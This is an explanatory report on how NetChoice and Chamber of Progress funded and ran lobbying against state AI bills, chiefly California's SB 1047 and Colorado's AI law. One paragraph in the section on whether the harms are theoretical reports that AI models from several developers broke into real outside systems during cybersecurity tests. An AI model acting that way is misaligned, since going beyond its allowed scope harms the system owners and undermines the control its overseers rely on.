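# NetChoice and Chamber of Progress: Lobbying Against State AI Laws, 2023–2025

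## The two groups, their funders and their spending

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress are American trade associations, non-profits that their member technology companies fund to advance shared interests. US tax law classifies trade associations under section 501(c)(6), which lets them lobby without limit. Both groups work in Washington and in state capitals, and between 2023 and 2025 both opposed a series of state AI bills. The best known was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models.

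A state bill has to pass both chambers of the legislature (Nebraska has only one) and then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures rarely override vetoes, and in most states doing so takes a supermajority. A lobby group therefore has several chances to stop or change a bill. It can testify in committee, press for amendments, try to win the floor vote and, if all that fails, send the governor a letter asking for a veto, known as a veto request. It can also lobby Congress. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can go further and displace state law on a subject altogether, which lawyers call preemption. A group that obtains preemption no longer has to fight bills on that subject state by state.

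### A free-market group and a centre-left one

NetChoice began work in Washington in 2001 for online businesses that faced legal barriers to e-commerce. Its *About Us* page gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression" and lists limited government among its principles. Much of the history on that page covers disputes with states: a suit against Maine over a law on minors' use of online services, suits against six states over internet sales tax, and later challenges to Florida's and Texas's laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The group also campaigned for state tax rules that suit data centres. NetChoice already had a state operation well before the AI bills arrived. Its *2021 In Review* (2022) counted 37 members, 99 items of state testimony and legal filings, and 19 items of federal testimony.

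Chamber of Progress is much younger than NetChoice. Adam Kovacevich incorporated it in November 2020 and launched it the following March. He had led Google's policy and external affairs team and then run government relations for the scooter company Lime. The group describes itself as centre-left. Its apparent strategy, according to the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones (2021), was to back key parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation of technology. NetChoice can make a small-government case to Republicans, while Chamber of Progress addresses Democrats, who control the California legislature.

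### Who pays

Membership changes, so any list of members is accurate only for its date. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that Chamber of Progress's partners at its launch in March 2021 included Amazon, Google, Facebook (now Meta), Twitter (now X) and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Apple was a partner by the end of that year. Later accounts differ on whether Meta still funds the group.

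Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* named Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Snap and X as NetChoice members in January 2025. TikTok had left in May 2024, and two people told Politico that the office of the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had pressed NetChoice to drop it. By January 2026 the roster included Amazon, Meta, X and OpenAI, which had not been on it a year earlier. Google was missing from that roster, although two other Alphabet companies, Waymo and Wing, were on it, which may be part of why accounts of Google's membership differ. This evidence suggests that OpenAI joined after the fight over SB 1047 and was not a member when NetChoice wrote its 2024 letters.

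Neither group publishes how much each company gives. The main public record of their money is Form 990, the annual return in which a US non-profit reports its income, spending, senior pay and grants. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names, but a payment can occasionally be traced through the donor. For example, Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, shows that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another tech trade body, granted NetChoice $518,750 in 2022 for joint litigation about online platforms.

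NetChoice received $3.5m in membership dues and $30.6m in other contributions in 2022, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces tax returns line by line. In 2023 dues came to $1.0m and other contributions to $14.3m. Dues therefore cover very little of the budget, and the rest seems to depend on what funders choose to add each year.

### The peak of 2022

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those for NetChoice in 2024 come from *Netchoice*, a page on the grant-research site Kindora. The rest come from *Netchoice* and *Chamber Of Progress*, two entries in the collection of tax returns kept by the news organisation ProPublica.

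| Year | NetChoice revenue | NetChoice expenses | Chamber of Progress revenue | Chamber of Progress expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 24.2 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

NetChoice's revenue rose from $3.2m in 2020 to $34.1m in 2022. The increase came too early to have much to do with AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and SB 1047 dates from February 2024. The big fight of 2022 was over the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a federal antitrust bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley. The bill, which never reached a floor vote, would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own services. Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022) reported that such restrictions had never been closer to passing.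 Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) found that by September Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95m on lobbying since 2021. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the companies, cites a Bloomberg estimate that more than $120m was spent separately on ads against the bill by November.

The groups did not name the bill in their tax returns, so the link between their spending and the bill is inferred from the timing and from who received the money. NetChoice paid $7.2m to Plus Communications, a public-relations firm, and $5.7m to Remington Research, a polling firm. Chamber of Progress recorded $20.4m as "project expenses" and paid a total of $20.2m to its five largest contractors, which work in public affairs, digital campaigning, advertising and polling, according to its return on Siviq. The FCC's *Political Files* (2022), where broadcasters record their dealings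 with political and issue advertisers, include several Chamber of Progress documents from that June.

The known advertising does not account for all of this. AdImpact's *Campaign Spending Analysis* attributes $4m to Chamber of Progress and $927,000 to NetChoice, compared with more than $22m for CCIA, but it covers only part of one campaign, from late May to mid-July 2022, and leaves out polling and direct lobbying. The antitrust fight is still by far the most likely explanation, because income fell by 55% at NetChoice and 71% at Chamber of Progress after the bill died.

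NetChoice's revenue rose another 48% in 2024, and its spending rose 63%. That year, California considered SB 1047, the Supreme Court heard NetChoice's cases against Florida and Texas, and the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on children's use of social media that much of the industry opposed. Nobody outside the group can say how much of the extra spending went on AI.

### Lobbying, lawyers and the missing AI figure

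"Lobbying spending" can mean several quite different sums. NetChoice's 2022 and 2023 returns on Siviq break down its costs as follows, again in millions of dollars, with the Chamber of Progress return for 2022 alongside.

| Type of cost | NetChoice 2022 | NetChoice 2023 | Chamber of Progress 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expenses | 31.60 | 13.19 | 24.24 |
| Outside lobbying fees | 16.42 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
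| "Project expenses" | – | – | 20.39 |
| Advertising | 2.87 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Outside legal fees | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| Grants to other groups | 3.57 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Pay and benefits | 2.48 | 2.78 | 1.90 |

Spending labels in the groups' tax returns can mislead. Chamber of Progress reported only $255,000 in lobbying fees for 2022, but elsewhere in the same return it classed all $24.2m of its spending as the kind of lobbying and political cost that companies cannot deduct from their taxes. Both groups had few staff in 2022, 12 at NetChoice and 18 at Chamber of Progress, and most of their money went to outside firms. By 2023 lawsuits were one of NetChoice's main activities, but only about a tenth of its spending went to outside lawyers, including $889,346 to the appellate firm Clement & Murphy.

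Spending on registered federal lobbying is smaller still. Minkin found that NetChoice reported a record $677,500 for 2024, up 25% from 2023. The 2023 figure was therefore roughly $540,000, about an eighth of the lobbying fees on the group's tax return for that year. Much of the gap is probably because the federal register covers dealings with Congress and the executive branch, while the tax return figure also includes state lobbying and campaigns that urge the public to press their legislators.

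Member companies also lobby for themselves, on a larger scale. In 2024 Meta spent $24.4m on federal lobbying, 36 times NetChoice's figure, while Alphabet spent $14.8m and OpenAI $1.8m. In 2025 the sums grew to $26.3m for Meta, $16.6m for Alphabet and $3.0m for OpenAI, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. NetChoice's registered federal spending is small by comparison, but it doesn't cover most of the group's work.

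State lobbying is harder to total because each state keeps its own register under its own rules. Wisconsin's *NetChoice* entry, for instance, lists the group's interests as antitrust, content moderation, data centres, privacy and a few other subjects, but not AI. In California, an organisation that employs lobbyists reports its total spending each quarter and the bills it worked on, but not how much it spent on each bill. Google, Meta and CCIA also lobby there on their own behalf. Much of Google's 2024 spending in California concerned a bill to make platforms pay news publishers, so counting all of it with the two groups' as spending against SB 1047 would greatly overstate the amount spent opposing that bill.

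The federal filings have the same gap. Form 990 sorts costs by type, such as fees, salaries and travel, and lobbying reports list bills without giving the amount spent on each. One report in the U.S. Senate's register that names NetChoice staff, for example, lists the antitrust bills they worked on but no amount for any of them. When a lobbyist works on both a privacy bill and an AI bill, no public record shows how the time was divided, so any figure for what either group spent on AI is a guess.

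### Grants to allies

NetChoice also pays other organisations. On its 2022 tax return, it reported nothing on the line for grants but listed $3.57m as "sponsorships", and a schedule names 18 recipients. The largest sum, $2.11m, went to 45Committee, a conservative political group. TechFreedom, a Washington think tank that later signed a letter against SB 1047, received $450,000 that year, $250,000 in 2023 and $365,000 in 2024. Most of the others are free-market institutes, some national (the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the American Enterprise Institute) and some with influence in a single state, such as the James Madison Institute in Florida. Smaller sums went to ALEC Action, an arm of a network that circulates model bills among conservative state legislators. Total grants fell to $1.3m in 2023 and then rose to about $2.4m in 2024, according to the list on Kindora.

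NetChoice's largest grant of 2024 was $580,000 to Patriot Voices, an advocacy group that the former Republican senator Rick Santorum founded with his wife Karen. Patriot Voices was campaigning against the Kids Online Safety Act, and the grant made up more than three-quarters of the roughly $740,000 it raised that year, according to Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. A year earlier, NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised. Issue One campaigns for online-safety laws, but its figures for both grants match NetChoice's tax filings. It objects that legislators hear from groups with innocuous names and cannot tell which depend on industry money.

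The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organisations that later filed amicus briefs (written arguments from people or groups who are not parties to a case) supporting its side in court. The effect of the grants is less clear. NetChoice described them all as general support in its returns, and an institute that has opposed regulation for years would very likely have continued to do so without the money. That argument is weaker for Patriot Voices, which got about three-quarters of its income from NetChoice.

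Chamber of Progress gives far less. According to Grantable's *Chamber of Progress*, it gave $150,000 across five grants in 2024 and $101,017 in 2022, including $10,000 to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to state legislatures. It has kept more in reserve, with net assets of $14.0m at the end of 2024, enough for about 20 months at that year's rate of spending.

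### Are they front groups?

Critics have called both groups fronts. In *The Two Faces of Big Tech*, Accountable Tech accuses Google, Meta and others of pursuing unpopular legal theories through NetChoice while "hiding behind a front group". The Washington Times (2021) reported that when Chamber of Progress launched, the industry's opponents on the left and right called it the latest guise of tech lobbying. Klobuchar later described it as the tech companies' own Chamber of Commerce.

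Neither group fits the label "front group" very well if the term means a group that conceals its backers. Both publicly name their corporate members, though not how much each company gives, and NetChoice calls itself a trade association. A stronger criticism would be that the companies control the groups. When Chamber of Progress launched, Kovacevich told Axios that companies would contribute money but, unlike at other Washington groups, would not sit on the board or vote on policy. According to the group's 2022 tax return, partners also have no veto, and the group keeps to its principles "even when its partner organizations disagree". Four of its five voting board members counted as independent. NetChoice's return for the same year lists four voting directors, two of them independent, and no members with the power to elect the board.

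Those rules determine who votes, but a company without a vote can still have influence because it can stop paying, and Chamber of Progress's annual revenue fell by $21m between 2022 and 2023. In a leaked email from the spring of 2021, a Google public-affairs employee asked colleagues to help the new group recruit and mentioned "regular communication" with it. A position that cost the largest partners money would be good evidence of independence. The closest example in the group's early record is its April 2021 support for a higher corporate tax rate, though Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos had endorsed an increase earlier that month.

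## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to make companies that train the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The bill changed a great deal over the next seven months, and some of the objections Chamber of Progress raised in March fit the early text much better than the final one.

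### What the bill required

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar capability. That threshold was about ten times the computation used to train the largest models of the time. The bill required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. A developer that could not rule this out had to put security measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before training.

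The version that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination. Developers instead had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill listed these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
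- mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill would also have required developers to test models before release, publish a redacted safety protocol and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. It would have barred them from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and employees who reported violations would have gained legal protection.

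| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m of computing; also covered models that someone retrains with at least 3×10^25 operations costing over $10m |
| Sworn statements | Safety determinations certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
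| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Only training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost excluding labour, 30% for repeat violations | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeats, and only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
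| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with enforcement by the attorney general |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the limit on enforcement the most significant amendment and says it bars the attorney general from suing until critical harm is imminent or has occurred. The final text seems slightly stronger than that, because it applies this condition to the large fines but not to injunctions, which a court could apparently have granted earlier.

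### From the March letter to the veto requests

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March. Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director of technology policy, argued that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI instead of developers. He said it made developers guard against "every conceivable harm" and protected the largest companies from new rivals. He praised one part of the bill, a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute.

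Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the letter at length in their analysis for the 2 April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). They listed nine opponents, including Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) but not NetChoice. Chamber of Progress reported in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that it had raised concerns at hearings in both chambers and throughout the amendment process.

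Its main complaint in March was that a positive safety determination looked "effectively impossible" because developers had to make it before they knew what a model could do. O'Boyle predicted that this would halt development of covered models. The committee's staff agreed that most developers probably couldn't make the determination before training, but pointed out that they could still go ahead with precautions. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), conceded that asking developers to assess a model that did not yet exist was confusing.

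Chamber of Progress also ran a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which warned that developers who failed to foresee a harm could face up to four years in prison for perjury. The early bill contained a perjury clause, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, not just a wrong prediction. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that legislators removed that clause and the Frontier Model Division in the last round of amendments. The same round also moved mandatory audits up from 2028 to 2026, a change against the industry's interests.

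At the end of August, NetChoice (2024) and Chamber of Progress signed the joint letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The other signatories were the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom, which had received grants from NetChoice. The copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August, a day before the Assembly voted on the bill. The groups acknowledged that Wiener had accepted amendments in good faith, but argued that none of them could fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

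The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the campaign, by 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown since it first approved the bill 32–1, but the campaign's success now depended on the governor.

### Development or misuse

Supporters of regulating misuse argue that a general-purpose model is a tool, and that the law should punish the person who uses it to commit a crime. In its *Floor Alert*, CalChamber compared developer liability to holding an engine's designer liable for any dangerous car that someone later builds around it. On this view, a duty on developers burdens every legitimate use of a model to prevent a few criminal ones, and criminals can turn to models built elsewhere.

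Wiener responded in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* by criticizing the habit of waiting for technology to do harm "and then wringing our hands". Prosecution after a mass-casualty attack does little for the victims, and the developer is usually the only party able to test a model before release. Developers also already owe a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, as Brookings pointed out, so the bill mostly spelled out what that duty meant for frontier models.

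The misuse argument also does not cover one of the four harms in the bill, a disaster caused by a model acting with little human oversight. There may be no misuser to prosecute in that case, which the eight groups' letter did not address.

Their second argument was that developers cannot foresee or control what other people do with a model. This argument is strongest for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download and change. Some of the best evidence for it came from the Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill. Under the bill, a developer would stay responsible for a modified copy until someone else had retrained it with 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". Yet OpenAI had reported that its models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 training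 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications.

The final bill, however, required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Courts were to consider how a developer's precautions compared with those of its peers, and the bill excluded harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. The joint letter acknowledged the new wording but then quoted eight members of Congress who said it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control" what users do. The bill no longer required anything close to that. CalChamber's warning that developers would be "automatically liable" also didn't match the final text. It was still fair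 to worry about how courts would apply reasonable care to a model that its developer can't recall, and some companies might have stopped releasing weights because of that uncertainty.

### Were the harms theoretical?

In March O'Boyle dismissed the bill's scenarios as "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". The Senate committee's staff replied that this stood "in direct contrast" to public warnings from industry leaders and prominent researchers. They cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI signed by, among others, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill itself.

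The August letter still called the harms "entirely theoretical", but its evidence was only that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause a mass-casualty event. That was true, and Wiener did not dispute it. He had told the Judiciary Committee that testing suggested current models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them. The disagreement was therefore about whether to act before the first disaster, and the lack of one so far does not settle it.

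The groups also cited what they called the latest independent academic research, quoting a statement that models like ChatGPT cannot acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. Their footnote cites a ScienceDaily news item about *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a 2024 paper by Sheng Lu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath. Lu's team ran more than 1,000 experiments, on models no larger than GPT-3, to test whether large models develop abilities that nobody trained into them. They concluded that the apparent new abilities came from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

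This is weak support for the letter's claim. The experiments did not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and a model could do that without developing any abilities on its own if it follows instructions well and knows enough. The paper also predates the models that developers now train to reason at length and carry out long tasks as agents, so it provides little evidence about what those models can do.

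Later events have made the autonomous scenarios harder to dismiss. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. None of these incidents was a mass-casualty event, so they do not contradict the groups' narrow claim.

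### Incumbents and unclear definitions

The claim that the bill favoured incumbents appeared in the March letter and on the campaign page, but the August letter did not repeat it. The bill's first version placed most duties on "non-derivative" models, those trained from scratch, and largely exempted models built on top of existing ones. O'Boyle argued that this would reward companies for building on the largest existing models and discourage newcomers from training their own. The argument had some merit in March, because the bill then set no minimum cost for the models it covered and could have reached a cheaper model that matched the leaders' performance. Compliance also tends to burden a small company more than it burdens Google.

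Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100m, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. Later amendments added the $100m threshold to the bill and removed the test based on performance. They also made developers responsible for derivatives as well as originals, so a company could not claim an exemption by copying its own model. Legislators also cut a rule requiring transparent prices for computing and model access, which Wiener had included to help startups, and reduced CalCompute to a plan for a future cluster. The August letter criticized the change to CalCompute.

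The groups' complaint about definitions was better founded. The Senate committee's staff wrote in April that the definition of a covered model lacked clarity. By August the groups had shifted their criticism to the $100m test, which relied on "average market prices of cloud compute". They argued that large customers negotiate private discounts, so no such average exists in practice and developers would be at the mercy of regulators.

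This would hardly have mattered to most companies, since few train models that cost anywhere near $100m. The bill also let developers estimate the cost themselves, provided the estimate was reasonable. The letter correctly said that a state agency could revise the definition starting in 2027, but it did not mention that the agency could change only the computing thresholds, not the $100m floor.

The groups missed a better example, what looks like a drafting slip that affected a central question of liability. The final text defines one kind of derivative as a copy retrained with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10m. Read literally, this leaves out cheaply retrained copies, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the rule leaves the original developer responsible for exactly those copies.

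### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agrees with some points in the two groups' letters but rejects one of their main claims. The table compares his message with those letters and with a separate veto request that CalChamber (2024) and 13 other organisations sent on 6 September.

| Argument | NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | CalChamber coalition | Newsom |
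|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate how people use AI, not its development | Yes | Yes | Partly: wanted rules to reflect where and how a system is deployed |
| A model's size is a poor guide to its risk | Not raised | Yes | Yes, the main objection |
| The bill would hold back innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| The harms are theoretical | Yes | Partly: threats not "imminent" | Rejected |
| Leave the subject to the federal government | Not raised | Yes | Rejected |
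| Key terms are unclear | Yes | Yes | Not raised |
| The bill favours incumbents | In March only | Not raised | Not raised |

Newsom's main reason was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This reasoning supports covering more models, which neither trade association wanted. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. This second objection was closest to the groups' preference for regulating uses, although they wanted to punish people who misuse AI, while Newsom was also concerned about risky deployments by anyone.

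Newsom agreed with Wiener that a law was needed. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations". Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

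### Who can claim the veto

The two trade associations were part of a large, well-connected opposition. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI among the companies that resisted the bill, and *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that the bill had caused a stir at Meta and Alphabet. Investors opposed it too. Chamber of Progress listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as an opponent, and the National Venture Capital Association signed CalChamber's request. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Newsom against the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and one of the state's most powerful Democrats, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Any of these opponents could plausibly have mattered more to a Democratic governor than NetChoice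 did.

Newsom also had doubts before either veto request arrived. CalChamber's letter quotes him warning at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year that over-regulating AI could put California in "a perilous position." The main objection in his veto message, that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk, appears in CalChamber's letters but not in the March letter or the joint one. CalChamber and its allies had made that argument since the spring. This makes it harder to credit the joint letter with the veto, though it doesn't prove that CalChamber and its allies persuaded Newsom, who could have heard the argument from many people.

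Credit for the amendments is just as hard to assign. Brookings attributes the limit on lawsuits filed before any harm occurs to a request from Anthropic. The Assembly privacy committee quoted CalChamber to explain why it was removing the determination before training, although Chamber of Progress had made much the same objection in March. The committee linked the narrower shutdown rule to complaints from open-source developers. Chamber of Progress may have reinforced each of these demands, but other opponents were making all of them, and the bill might well have failed without Chamber of Progress or NetChoice.

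## Other state AI bills and the use of lawsuits

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the California legislature, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, a broad AI law. Chamber of Progress opposed this law as well, although it dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophes.

### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination against protected groups. The law also required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

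After the law passed, a state task force considered how to amend it, and Chamber of Progress sent in its objections. Its letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), is dated 17 December 2025 but was online well before then and probably dates from December 2024. In it Kouri Marshall, one of the group's state lobbyists, argued that AI was hard to define without also covering ordinary software, and cited the law's long list of exceptions as evidence. He also warned that stricter rules for online decisions would give businesses a reason to discriminate offline. He wrote that Colorado's civil rights laws already applied to algorithms and that legislators could close any loopholes sector by sector. At a minimum, he wanted the state to delay the law.

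The point about definitions was reasonable. Marshall's broader complaint, that legislators had regulated technology instead of policing harm, is harder to reconcile with the group's argument on SB 1047 that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI. Colorado's law applied only to high-risk uses and put duties on the businesses using the systems, yet the group still objected. Existing civil rights law also has a practical gap, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that an algorithm was involved or how it treated other people. Impact assessments would have produced some of that evidence.

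Colorado delayed the law from February to 30 June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires companies to disclose and keep records of automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it. It includes special accommodations for health care, insurers, creditors and schools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

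Chamber of Progress therefore got its delay and a much weaker law, though not the purely sector-by-sector approach it preferred. Its letter was probably a small part of the reason. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had reservations about the original law. Even the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

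### California's 2025 bills

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care. On the same day, NetChoice asked him to veto five other bills in a letter, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), that did not mention SB 53. Asking for a veto had little point by then, so the omission does not mean that NetChoice accepted the bill.

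Only two of the five bills were about AI. The table lists NetChoice's objections and Newsom's actions, as reported in NetChoice's *Gov. Newsom Slaps a Warning Label, New ID Checks on Free Speech*.

| Bill | What it would do | About AI? | NetChoice's main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 56 | Make social media platforms show children mental health warnings | No | Forces platforms to speak for the state | Signed |
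| AB 1043 | Make app stores send apps a signal of the user's age | No | Privacy risks, and limits on lawful content | Signed |
| SB 771 | Make platforms liable for content that aids hate crimes | No | Punishes protected speech, perhaps even news reports | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 | Bar companion chatbots for minors unless they meet set conditions | Yes | Vague, and makes the state a judge of truth | Vetoed |
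| SB 7 | Regulate employers' use of automated systems | Yes | Compliance costs of $524m to $1bn a year | Vetoed |

The two AI bills had little in common with SB 1047, though Lilly called them "more of the same". They regulated particular uses of AI rather than catastrophic risk. On practical grounds, he argued that companies would respond to AB 1064's vague list of harms by dropping products for children, including educational and mental health tools. He also objected to a condition that chatbots "prioritize factual accuracy", because the state would then decide which statements were true, including statements of religious belief. That was a more serious constitutional point than anything the two groups had raised against SB 1047. The cost estimate for SB 7 came from CalChamber.

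Lilly made First Amendment arguments against four of the bills, all except SB 7. Newsom signed two of those four and vetoed the other two, along with SB 7. The threat of a lawsuit did not determine whether he signed a bill. Lilly complained that legislators get their "political victories" long before a court strikes a law down.

### From veto request to injunction

A trade association that loses in the legislature can still go to court. NetChoice usually warns that a bill is unconstitutional, waits for the governor to sign it, and then asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case proceeds. If the judge grants the injunction before the law takes effect, the companies may not have to comply for years, even if the state eventually wins.

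NetChoice followed this sequence with AB 56. Starting in 2027, the law requires warnings when a child logs on and after extended use, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). In his letter, Lilly rejected the comparison with warnings about carcinogens, arguing that speech is not a toxic product, and noted that NetChoice was already challenging a similar law in Colorado. After the signing, NetChoice repeated that AB 56 would not survive in court. It sued in October 2026, a little over two months before the start date. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* quotes NetChoice's argument that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

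By then, the Colorado case had shown how effective a lawsuit could be. HB 24-1136 required platforms to tell users under 18 how social media affects their brains and health. Platforms could comply by showing a pop-up after an hour's use in a day, or at any time between 10pm and 6am, and repeating it at least every 30 minutes. NetChoice sued on 14 August 2025 and won an injunction 12 weeks later, according to its timeline (NetChoice, 2025).

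The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) depended on how strictly to review the law. Weiser, defending it, argued that the state was only requiring businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information, which courts usually review leniently. Judge William Martínez disagreed. He found that the platforms were probably engaged in expression and that the state was making them deliver its own message, so he applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. He accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but found that the law probably failed the rest of the test. Weiser had conceded that NetChoice would meet the other requirements for an injunction if it was likely to win on the merits, so Martínez granted the injunction.

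Colorado has appealed. Eighteen attorneys general are supporting it with an amicus brief, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), which describes the warnings as "fact-based notices" about addictive products. Minnesota faces a similar suit, and in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) its lawyers compare NetChoice's members to tobacco companies, which also promised that their products were safe and used the First Amendment to fight warning labels. NetChoice filed a fourth suit of this kind, against New York, on 13 November 2026, according to Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026).

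The tobacco comparison is good rhetoric, but it assumes that a social media feed is a product rather than speech. That is the main legal question, and the Supreme Court has answered only part of it.

### What Moody decided

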